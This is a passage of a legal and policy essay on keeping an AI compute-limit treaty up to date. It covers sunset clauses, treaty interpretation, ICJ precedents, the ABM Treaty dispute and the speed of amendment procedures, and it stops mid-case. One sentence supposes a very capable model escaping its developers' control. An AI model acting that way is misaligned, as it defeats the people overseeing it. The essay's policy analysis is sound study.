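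New START had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia could extend by up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that would cover more Russian weapons and eventually China, and it let most of the remaining time pass without an extension. President Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. The two governments extended it for the full five years on 3 February, with two days left.

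The extension was quick partly because the treaty already provided for it, so the US Senate did not have to vote again. The deadline led the parties to keep the treaty, but they did not update any of its limits.

New START did not provide for another extension. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits. At the NPT review that spring, Russia and China urged the United States to consider the Russian offer. The United States wanted talks that included China, which replied that it had "no interest in them".

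### Does a deadline make governments renegotiate?

Supporters of sunset clauses expect a deadline to force governments to renegotiate. The best evidence for this is New START. The original START treaty expired in December 2009, and the United States and Russia signed New START to replace it four months later. But the new treaty took effect only in February 2011, so inspections stopped for 14 months. New START's own deadlines led only to an extension in 2021 and to no agreement in 2026.

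The NPT's parties also achieved more before the treaty's 1995 deadline than they have since 2010. This does not prove that permanence caused the decline, because relations between the United States, Russia and China were much better in the 1990s, and bad relations have damaged treaties with and without expiry dates. The BWC has never had an expiry date, yet its parties agreed on important additions in 1986 and 1991.

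Sunset clauses can also reassure wary states, as the 25-year term did for Italy and West Germany. A government unsure how AI will develop may accept a five-year limit when it would refuse a permanent one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a fixed term is easy to verify, since everyone can tell when it has ended, and that it could allow time to work out better conditions for relaxing the limits.

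A right of withdrawal already offers some of this reassurance. A party can leave the NPT or the BWC with three months' notice if it considers that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. But a government that withdraws has to explain itself and take the blame. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. An expiry date makes leaving much easier, because a government only has to let the treaty lapse.

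### Ending at a bad moment

A treaty's expiry date doesn't depend on whether its limits are still useful. New START expired during the war in Ukraine, when the United States and Russia had hardly any trust left and limits were arguably most valuable. An AI treaty might likewise come up for renewal just after a new government had taken office, or when one country thought it was about to take the lead in AI.

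The danger of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Under New START, either country could end the limits by refusing a new deal. Indonesia's 1995 proposal for the NPT would have renewed the treaty automatically for another 25 years unless a majority decided otherwise. The first renewal would have been due in 2020, when the pandemic forced the parties to postpone their review, but the treaty would probably have survived because renewal was automatic.

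Another objection is that a known end date rewards those who prepare for it. Interwar naval treaties barred the main powers from starting new battleships, with few exceptions, until the end of 1936. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would end the 1922 Washington treaty, so the other powers knew the limits would soon lapse. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could.

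Finke expects AI developers to do the same, using the last months of an agreement to prepare for larger training runs. They could also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. The effects would come much faster than with battleships, which took years to build. Suppose a company runs permitted models on 100,000 H100 chips. If it switched them to training when a limit of 10^24 FLOP expired, and they worked at 40% of their top speed, it could pass the old limit in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The company would also have every algorithm its researchers had discovered while the limit was in force.

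### How often should an AI treaty come up for review?

Algorithms improve far too quickly for a training limit to be reviewed only every five years, or even every three, as some AI treaty drafts provide. There should be a separate, faster procedure for updating the limit, so that changes do not depend on a review conference that may fail.

Reviews would then deal with larger questions, such as whether compute is still the right thing to limit and whether the definition of training fits what developers do. The answers can change within about two years, roughly the time between the first reasoning models and Pachocki's perplexity proposal. A review every two years therefore seems reasonable, and a majority of the parties should be able to call one sooner. The BWC allowed this for its first review, according to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

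Frequent reviews would burden the parties if they resembled those of the NPT, which involve three preparatory meetings and a four-week conference. Some delegations to the BWC talks have only one person available most of the time. An AI review could be shorter if it had a narrow agenda and began with the experts' latest report. The parties should also vote on each decision separately, so that a dispute about one country does not block an unrelated change to a definition.

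Expiry needs a longer interval than review, because governments and companies have to plan around it. Finke suggests a first term of five years. That could help persuade doubtful governments to join, but the treaty should renew automatically unless a majority votes to end it. The most powerful states might insist on a stronger means of exit. If so, a right to withdraw would be safer than an expiry date, which would end the limits for everyone.

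If the parties choose a fixed end date, they should decide on renewal at least a year before it, while inspectors still have access to data centres. They could also keep the inspections and reporting duties in force for a year or two after the training limit ends. Under New START, the checks stopped more than three years before the limits did. An AI treaty would be safer if the limit ended first, because a government that could still see its rivals' training runs would have less reason to start a large one of its own the day the limit ended.

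## Can a treaty change through interpretation alone?

A review conference can agree on what a treaty's words mean even if it cannot amend the treaty. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did this when they reaffirmed that their ban covers new scientific developments, which required no ratification by parliaments. An AI treaty could use this method only as far as the general rules of treaty interpretation allow, and those rules make it easier to apply existing words to new technology than to change a number written in the text.

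### What the parties agree a treaty means

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) adds three things that an interpreter must take into account:

- any later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty
- subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do in applying the treaty, if it establishes that they agree on its meaning
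- other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

Suppose an AI treaty requires governments to inspect "data centres", and a company puts its chips on a ship. If the parties jointly state that the term includes ships, that is a later agreement. If governments instead openly inspect such ships for years and nobody protests, that may be subsequent practice.

The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces 13 conclusions that the International Law Commission adopted in 2018. Under these conclusions, an agreement on a treaty's meaning requires a common understanding that the parties know about and accept, but it need not be legally binding. It carries more weight if it is clear and specific, and practice carries more weight if the parties repeat it. A party's silence can count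 as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction. If a committee of independent experts publishes its own reading of the treaty, a party that stays silent is not presumed to accept it.

The conduct of companies is not subsequent practice, though it can help explain what governments are doing. If every AI developer left reinforcement learning out of its compute reports, that alone would not change the meaning of "training", but the meaning might change if governments knowingly accepted those reports for years.

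A decision by a conference of the parties, whatever its form, can also count as a later agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance" on what the treaty means. Adoption by consensus is not enough to show such agreement, because a government may let a decision pass without accepting the legal interpretation it relies on.

The Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, shows how much such a decision can achieve. In 1995 its parties adopted an amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, but the convention did not make clear whether that meant the parties in 1995 or the current ones. The UN's lawyers favoured their usual method of counting current parties. In 2011 the conference decided by consensus to count only states that had been parties when it adopted the amendment.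 The ban took effect in December 2019, when the convention had 187 parties. The lawyers' method would have required 141 acceptances, far more than the ban had.

### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

Some delegations had wondered whether the Basel decision itself required an amendment. The 2018 conclusions presume that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend it. They add that the power to amend a treaty by practice "has not been generally recognized".

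The International Law Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention included an article allowing subsequent practice to modify a treaty, but governments voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete it. Some feared trouble with their own constitutions, because governments that can change a treaty by departing from its text in practice can avoid asking their parliaments. Germany's constitutional court faced this problem in a case over NATO's 1999 strategy.

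Courts have nevertheless accepted some readings that a treaty's text does not clearly support. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for most decisions, but the Council has long adopted decisions even when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, accepted this practice in 1971 without calling it an amendment.

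The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2010. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allowed the death penalty, but nearly all its parties had by then ratified a protocol abolishing the penalty, and none was carrying out executions. The court found this "strongly indicative" that the exception no longer applied. But the practice mostly confirmed what governments had already ratified in another treaty, so the case is weak evidence that a treaty can be changed without ratification.

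### The meaning of "commerce" on the San Juan River

Evolutionary interpretation means reading a term by its present meaning instead of its meaning when the treaty was made. It was best known from human rights treaties until the International Court of Justice applied it to a treaty on river navigation in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009).

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would have excluded tourist boats. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court preferred Costa Rica's translation, partly because the rest of the sentence made no sense under Nicaragua's, and partly because both countries had used Costa Rica's wording in an 1880s arbitration.

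Nicaragua also argued that "commerce" in 1858 meant trade in goods and not services. The Court replied that the present meaning applied even if this was true. It presumes that parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, they must have known its meaning was likely to evolve, and the treaty was meant to last for a very long time. "Commerce" refers to a whole class of activity, and the 1858 treaty had no end date. Costa Rican boats could therefore carry paying passengers, including tourists.

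On this reasoning, a new meaning is consistent with what the parties originally intended, but the reasoning has limits. Costa Rica wanted "commerce" to cover almost any contact between people, including trips by police boats, and the Court rejected that reading because the word would then have restricted nothing. In earlier cases the Court had kept to the original meaning of narrower terms, such as "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 boundary agreement.

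The presumption would help an AI treaty that used broad wording and had no end date. It would be weaker for a treaty with a five-year term, because negotiators who expected to return to the text so soon would have had less reason to leave its meaning open. A fixed duration reassures wary governments, but it could make a treaty harder to update by interpretation.

### When some parties object

Whaling was a harder test because the parties disagreed about what they had agreed to. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments license the killing of whales for scientific research. Japan, which had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling, ran a large programme in the Antarctic under this exception. Australia sued in 2010, relying partly on resolutions by the whaling commission urging governments to use non-lethal methods where possible. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*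 records Japan's reply that many of these resolutions had passed by very narrow majorities and despite its opposition.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding resolutions of the International Whaling Commission can help to interpret the whaling convention if they are adopted by consensus or unanimously. But many of the resolutions Australia cited lacked the support of some parties, notably Japan. The court therefore did not treat those resolutions as a later agreement on how to interpret the convention, or as practice that established such an agreement.

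Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four according to Scoop's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The Court found that the programme's design, including the number of whales Japan planned to kill, was not reasonable for its stated research aims. Australia won on the original wording of the exception, which the later resolutions had not changed.

The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The 1948 convention, adopted by the International Labour Organization (ILO), protects the right of unions to organise their "activities" but does not mention strikes. ILO committees had long held that it protects them, and employers' groups disagreed. The court found that a significant majority of the parties accepted the committees' reading, but that opposition from several others ruled out an agreement under Article 31(3).

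The Court still concluded, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It relied on the ordinary meaning of "activities", the convention's purpose and two human rights treaties, and used the majority's practice only to confirm the result. The judges did not define the right's exact scope, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

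An objecting party can prevent an agreed interpretation, but it cannot stop a court from reaching the same reading on other grounds. The court must have jurisdiction, however, and neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Courts are also slow. The ILO asked its question in November 2023 and got its answer 30 months later.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty meets the laser

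The closest precedent for an AI treaty is a dispute that never went to court, over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles because each side feared that the other might be readier to strike first if it could shield itself. Article III allowed a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

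The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles. Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles". If anyone created such systems, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion in the treaty's joint commission and agreement by amendment.

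In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. For such weapons, the treaty had two possible readings:

| Question | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| What is an ABM system? | Anything that does the job, because "currently" shows that the list of parts is only illustrative | Only systems using the kinds of parts known in 1972 |
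| What is Agreed Statement D for? | It stops the parties from deploying lasers at the permitted land sites without an amendment | It is the only provision that covers lasers at all |
| May a party test a laser in space? | No, Article V forbids it | Yes, only deployment is restricted |

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced the broad reading on television. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly agreed to ban work on new technologies, and that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the articles already covered them. His second argument has some force, but the traditional reading does give the statement a purpose. The Soviet government and most of the treaty's American negotiators rejected the broad reading. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad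 reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the traditional one.

The Senate objected that its consent to a treaty would mean little if a president could later adopt a different reading. It had approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, after officials had explained what the treaty prohibited. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and argued in March 1987 that these officials had presented the traditional reading. That December Congress passed a defence law that in effect barred tests relying on the broad reading. In 1988, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition that the United States would keep to the interpretation the president and the Senate had shared at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

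The broad reading had almost no support under Article 31(3). Only the United States held it, the other party protested, and the United States did not act on it. It still did damage, because for eight years neither side could be sure what the treaty allowed the other to test.

### A dividing line that never took effect

Both sides wanted to solve the ABM Treaty's other problem with new technology. The treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, but it forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic ones. It did not define the line between the two, which both countries needed as they developed better short-range defences.

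Talks began in late 1993 and took almost four years. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements that defined the line in numbers. The agreements allowed a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to systems with faster interceptors, but the parties could not agree whether those systems complied and left each government to judge its own.

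In Washington, it mattered whether these numbers clarified the treaty or changed it, because a 1994 law required Senate approval for any agreement that substantively modified it. Many Republican senators wanted to end the treaty, and President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate. Russia ratified them in 2000, but they never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

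### Is it a training run if the parameters stay the same?

An AI treaty could face a problem like the one the laser raised. Suppose it limits every "training run" to 10^24 FLOP. A developer uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model in the usual way, by adjusting its parameters. It then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to have the finished model work through millions of hard problems and save the successful methods in a library. Although its parameters have not changed since the first stage, the model consults the library whenever customers use it and performs like one trained well above the limit.

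The answer depends heavily on the treaty's wording. If the treaty defines training as "adjusting a model's parameters", the library is outside the limit. That definition is specific enough to leave little room for reinterpretation, so the parties would need an amendment to cover it.

If the treaty leaves "training run" undefined, both sides have a case. The developer's government would say that engineers have always understood training to mean changing parameters. Others would reply that the treaty exists to limit capability and that the term is generic, like "commerce". Their argument would be stronger if engineers began to call the new method training too.

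A broader definition, such as "any computation used to improve a model's capabilities", would clearly cover the library, but it might also cover a customer's copy of the model taking notes on its work. Interpretation is most useful in a case like this, because the parties could agree to count only computation whose results the developer supplies with the model. They could agree on this at one meeting, without ratification, and inspectors could apply the rule the next day.

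All this assumes that the developer's government accepts the decision. If it votes no, the other parties have only a majority resolution, like those on whaling. It is also unlikely to stay silent if silence would count as acceptance. It could even announce its own reading of the treaty, as McFarlane did, and let the developer continue while diplomats argued.

Agreed Statement D set out a procedure for dealing with future technology, but did not state plainly whether a party could develop and test that technology in the meantime. An AI treaty could reduce the damage by providing that any new method of improving a model counts towards the limit until the parties decide otherwise. A government that wanted an exception would then have to win agreement for it.

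### Why a number is different

Interpretation could extend the limit of 10^24 FLOP to the library, but it could not lower that limit to 10^23. "Commerce" can come to include tourism because it is a general term, whereas a number has no wider or more modern meaning for the parties to adopt.

The nearest counterexample is the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which the parties aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal, because decisions they adopted in 2021 and 2023 amounted to later agreements on what the treaty meant. But both numbers were already in the text, and the decisions only changed their relative importance. They could not have introduced a goal of 1°C. The 1.5°C goal is also a shared aim, whereas a training limit specifies what each government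 must forbid.

The parties to an AI treaty could still tighten the limit by counting the compute used for the library. This would raise the developer's total from 8 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and make a legal model illegal. But they could make this change only once, while better algorithms would keep loosening the limit every year.

The parties could also promise one another to stay below 3 × 10^23 FLOP while the treaty limit remained 10^24. The treaty would allow this because a limit does not oblige anyone to reach it. However, a government that later allowed a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would have broken only a political promise, and treaty inspectors would have to record the run as legal.

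## How much time do the fast procedures save?

Since interpretation cannot lower a training limit, the parties would have to change the number by a formal procedure. The time a fast procedure saves over ordinary ratification is hard to measure across all treaties. Environmental treaties offer the best evidence, because there are hundreds of them and governments often have to update them as the science changes.

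### What environmental treaties provide

*Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023), a survey in the Leiden Journal of International Law, covers 691 environmental treaties that three or more states signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half of them, 335, contain rules for amendment. These 335 treaties have 491 amendment procedures, since many use one for the main text and another for the annexes.

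The survey records the vote needed to adopt a change, the consent needed for it to take effect, and which parties it then binds. These rules could combine in 124 ways, 52 of which occur in real treaties. Bélanger and Morin grouped the combinations into four types by how much control, adaptability and flexibility each offers. Control is a single state's power over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily states can get the changes they want. Flexibility is how easily a state can get an exemption, so that different parties have different duties.

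| Type | How it works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | No change without every party's consent | 34% | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Any party can block adoption, but after that it can only keep itself out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A majority can adopt a change, and a party can stay out | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | A majority can adopt a change, and a party must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

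Under this scheme, the ICSID Convention has a hard veto, tacit acceptance under SOLAS is a soft majority procedure, and Montreal Protocol adjustments are a hard majority procedure.

Treaties have become more adaptable in that more of them have an amendment procedure. About a third of new environmental treaties had one until the end of the 1960s, compared with almost 70% by the early 2000s. But the procedures have not become looser. The median signing year is 1993 or 1994 for all four types of procedure, and more than half of the procedures still give every party a veto. When negotiators did give up the veto, they usually let unwilling states stay out of the change.

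Vetoes are most common in small treaties and in treaties where one party is much richer than the others. Treaties that include the United States or Russia tend towards the hard veto, while those that include China tend towards the soft majority, partly because China has mostly joined very large treaties. If AI negotiations follow this pattern, a small agreement that includes the United States would probably give every party a veto.

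### Do these clauses lead to more updates?

Treaties with an amendment procedure averaged 1.42 amendments each, 14 times the average of 0.10 for treaties without one. The procedures do not account for the whole difference, because negotiators are more likely to include a procedure when they expect to need it.

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tried to allow for such differences. Their data cover 371 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015 and count new protocols as well as amendments as changes. Only 141 treaties, or 38%, had ever changed. The study controlled for factors including a treaty's subject, the number of signatories and how differently those signatories voted at the UN. Treaties with clauses on amendments or supplements still changed at about twice the rate of the rest. For amendments alone, the rate was about five times as high. These ratios are not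 directly comparable with the 14-fold gap, but they suggest that other features of the treaties explain much of it. Laurens and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could explain both the clauses and the changes.

They also expected treaties to change more often if they provided for public participation or for committees of scientists and other outsiders. They found no such effect, and in one test these treaties had fewer amendments. This is a reason for caution about relying on an expert panel to keep an AI treaty current, but only a mild one, because the data record whether a treaty provides for outside advice, not whether the parties have to vote on it.

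Another study, *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, analyses 647 treaties and finds more amendments in those that restrict economic activity, as an AI treaty would. But all these figures measure how often treaties change, and each amendment to a frequently amended treaty may still have needed years to take effect.

### Two amendments that took years

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. On 8 December 2012, at a meeting in Doha, its parties adopted an amendment that set new targets for 37 countries for 2013 to 2020. Three-quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment before it could take effect, or 144 governments by the count of UNFCCC, the UN's climate body. Nigeria became the 144th in October 2020. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, according to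 the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020).

Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that most of the governments that had not ratified the amendment were in developing countries, which had no targets to meet. The delay did little harm, because by 2018 the 37 countries with targets had cut their emissions to 25.3% below the 1990 level, exceeding the 18% goal for 2020. AI companies might be less willing to act early, because a company that voluntarily kept to a lower training limit before it took effect could lose ground to one that did not.

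The Basel Convention's ban on exporting hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones took three times as long. The parties adopted it in September 1995. In 2011 they decided how to count acceptances, which set the number needed at 66 rather than the 120 that the UN's lawyers had calculated in 2004. Croatia supplied the last acceptance eight years later, and the ban took effect on 5 December 2019. The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) says that many governments had already banned such exports or imports under their own laws, so the ban had some effect before it was binding.

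Changes to the Basel Convention's annexes follow a faster procedure, which binds every party that does not opt out within six months of receiving the text. The UK government's *Amendments to the Basel Convention* (2024) gives dates for changes that the parties adopted in 2002, 2013 and 2019, all of which entered into force 10 to 13 months after adoption.

### From adoption to effect

The table shows how long after adoption various changes took effect. The last column shows how much a training limit would loosen in that time at g = 3.

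| Change | Route | Adoption to effect | Loosening at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichoks added to Schedule 1, 2019 | Annex change binding all parties | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments, 1990 and 1992 | Adjustment | 8–10 months | 2.1–2.5 |
| MARPOL annex amendment, shortest period | Tacit acceptance | 16 months | 4.3 |
| SOLAS amendments, usual period | Tacit acceptance | 18–24 months | 5.2–9 |
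| Basel plastic waste entries, 2019 | Annex change with opt-out | 20 months | 6.2 |
| Basel electronic waste entries, 2022 | Annex change with opt-out | 30 months | 16 |
| London Amendment, 1990 | Ratification | 25 months | 9.9 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Ratification | 27 months | 12 |
| Doha Amendment, 2012 | Ratification | 8 years | 6,600 |
| Basel ban amendment, 1995 | Ratification | 24 years | 280 billion |

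The largest factors are only illustrations, because g would not stay at 3 for eight years, let alone 24. But even if progress were much slower, at g = 1.5, an eight-year delay would still loosen a limit by a factor of about 26.

Amendments made through a fast procedure can still be delayed. The plastic waste rules entered into force in March 2020, but the parties had decided that the new entries would apply only from January 2021. They adopted the electronic waste rules in June 2022, but the depositary did not circulate the text until 1 July 2024, according to the Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments*. The six-month period for opting out did not start until the text was circulated.

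The table also leaves out the time governments spend negotiating before adoption, which a faster route to entry into force doesn't shorten. The Novichok listing took six months by this measure, but 27 months passed between the Salisbury attack and the new entries taking effect, long enough for a limit to loosen by a factor of about 12. Negotiators spent seven years on the Kigali Amendment before adopting it.

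### Is it the procedure or the subject?

Governments tend to use the fast procedures for easy changes, so the difference in the table may be due as much to the subjects as to the procedures. For example, the Basel ban ended a trade that some parties wanted to keep, while the plastic waste entries only made more shipments depend on the importing country's consent. The Doha Amendment and the Basel ban are also notorious for their delays, so they make ratification look slower than it usually is. But the table includes only changes that took effect. Adding the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973, which never got enough acceptances, would make ratification look worse.

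A fairer comparison is between the adjustment and the amendment that the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted in London in 1990. The adjustment took effect in eight months and the amendment in 25. The amendment was harder to accept because it covered new chemicals and set up a fund, but the two were much more alike than a list of waste types and an export ban.

Two-thirds of IMO's members must accept an amendment to its founding convention, and this can take many years even when the change is uncontroversial. In 1991 IMO adopted an amendment giving its Facilitation Committee, which works on reducing paperwork in ports, a formal place in the convention. Few governments can have had strong feelings about this, yet i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention* shows that it took 17 years to enter into force. An amendment adopted in 1993 to enlarge IMO's council took nine years. i-law's *Amendments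 to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* lists another set, adopted in December 2021, as not yet in force. An easy subject may even slow ratification, because governments are in no hurry to put a minor change before parliament. By contrast, safety rules that IMO adopts by tacit acceptance usually take effect within two years.

But ratification can be fairly quick if the treaty does not require too many governments to act. The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications. Going by the dates in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments*, the London, Beijing and Kigali amendments each entered into force a little over two years after adoption, about as long as a slow change takes under SOLAS. A fast procedure may therefore save a year and a half or less compared with the quickest ratifications. That still matters for a training limit, which at g = 3 would loosen by a factor of 2.1 in the eight months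 the London adjustment took and by a factor of 9.9 in the 25 months the London Amendment took. The greater benefit is protection against very long delays, because under tacit acceptance governments' failure to reply cannot hold up a change for eight years.

### When parties end up with different duties

Soft majority procedures are fast largely because nobody has to wait for parties that are unwilling to accept an amendment. The drawback is that the parties may no longer have the same duties, which lawyers call fragmentation. Bélanger and Morin measure it by treating a treaty as a set of promises between pairs of states. Six parties form 15 pairs. If one party stays out of an amendment, the old text still governs its five pairs. If two stay out, the old text governs nine of the 15, so a third of the members can keep most of the pairs under the old rules.

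If k of n parties stay out, the new text applies to (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parties. The Basel Convention had 187 parties when its ban took effect, and 97 of them had ratified it. The ban therefore covered 4,656 of 17,391 pairs, or about 27%. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) lists Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea among the countries that had not ratified. The ban was supposed to stop exports from rich countries like these.

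Parties to the Stockholm Convention also have different obligations. By Bélanger and Morin's count, Australia had accepted none of 20 chemicals added to the original list, India had accepted eight and China 11. Japan, Russia and Canada took on no new targets under the Doha Amendment.

Parties that opt out of an amendment sometimes change their minds. Several parties opted out of the Basel Convention's plastic waste rules, but all of them later withdrew their objections, according to the convention's secretariat. The United Nations' *Entry into force of amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025) records that Canada, Israel and New Zealand opted out of the electronic waste rules. They may also withdraw their objections.

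Counting pairs would give a misleading picture of an AI treaty, because a training limit matters far more in some countries than in others. Suppose the treaty had 150 parties and only the United States did not accept a new, lower limit. Almost 99% of the pairs would be under the new rule, but the United States has most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

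## May a treaty body bind states that did not agree to the change?

If every change to a treaty binds all its parties, they keep the same duties, and none can escape a lower training limit by rejecting it. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol and changes to the chemical weapons schedules work this way. But a government may then have to carry out a rule it voted against. International law has traditionally let states choose their own treaty obligations, and legal scholars disagree about how far a treaty can depart from that.

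### Is agreeing to the procedure enough?

The usual defence of binding an outvoted state is that it consented to the change when it ratified the treaty, because the voting procedure was in the text. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, finds that the newer procedures in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from the principle of consent, but also asks whether they should depart from it. A government that dislikes the results can also usually withdraw.

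Critics answer that this kind of consent can be too weak to count. Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007) quotes the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments a "pure legal fiction". Suppose a parliament ratifies an AI treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP because no company in the country is close to it. Three years later the other parties cut the limit to 10^24, and a local company has to cancel its next model. The parliament accepted the amendment procedure but never considered this effect on local companies.

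A state's consent to later changes is thinner when the treaty describes the power to make them vaguely. In 1999 the American legal scholar Daniel Bodansky distinguished specific consent to an obligation from general consent to a system of governance. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol knows which substances the parties can adjust and what majority they need, so its consent is fairly specific. Other treaties are much vaguer. The Institut de Droit International's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023) cites the London Convention on dumping waste at sea, whose parties may meet to "consider any additional action that may be required". It would be hard to argue that a state that ratified similar wording in an AI treaty had accepted a binding limit on its AI companies.

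Helfer also objects on practical grounds that a state may ignore a rule it never wanted, because no world police force can make it obey. Binding every state solves what Helfer calls the "participation deficit", the absence of states whose cooperation the treaty needs, but it can worsen the "compliance deficit", the failure of bound states to follow the rules. Helfer thinks treaties can avoid this trade-off when each state does better by complying, whatever the others do.

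Some AI rules would meet that condition, such as a common format for reporting compute, which benefits every party. Whether a training limit would meet it depends on what governments fear. A government that thinks a very capable model could escape its own developers' control has a reason to obey the limit even if others cheat. A government that fears only its rivals' models will be tempted to exceed the limit, and losing a vote is unlikely to change that.

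### What a veto costs

Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues that lawyers overvalue consent because they give too little attention to the agreements it prevents. Suppose a lower training limit would benefit 149 parties by 100 units in total and harm the remaining party by 30. The net gain would be 70, but if each party has a veto, the loser will refuse unless the others compensate it with at least 30 units. Such compensation is sometimes possible. On one reading of the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, developing countries accepted stricter patent and copyright rules in return for better access to foreign markets. In AI, however, the likely losers are too rich for the others to compensate.

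Guzman also argues that a rule can be legitimate without unanimity. Most people would consider a national parliament undemocratic if any small group could veto its laws. Consent does not guarantee compliance either, since many developing countries that accepted the patent rules were slow to follow them.

This argument is stronger for an AI treaty than for most others, because letting a state veto a change to the training limit would not preserve what the parties agreed. A fixed limit permits more capable models every year, and a state that joined for protection from such models did not consent to that either.

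Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, has some sympathy with the case against consent but considers it one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who should decide which questions. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, argues on democratic grounds that consent should work as an exception to the authority international law would otherwise have. These replies are most persuasive where a rule mainly affects one country. A treaty body should have no power over how a country uses AI in its schools, for example. A national veto is harder to defend when a model could cause a disaster abroad, because many of the people at risk have no vote in the country that trains it.

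The legal scholars Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope put less weight on formal consent. They argue that states come to treat rules as binding when the rules reflect shared understandings and meet certain standards, such as being public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and not retroactive. A treaty body could meet these standards and still outvote a party, though a government facing a very costly cut would probably care more about the vote than about how well the rule was drafted.

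### A pesticide in an American court

Even when a government votes for a change, its parliament may have had no say. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, faced this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into the soil before planting. A 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to permit. For 2005 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. Producers and importers could supply 7,659 tonnes, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. In their decisions, the parties also told governments to permit new production only if stocks were insufficient.

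The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the evidence suggested that stocks were at least as large as the country's entire allowance for the year. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law, because the Clean Air Act allows exemptions only if they are consistent with the Protocol.

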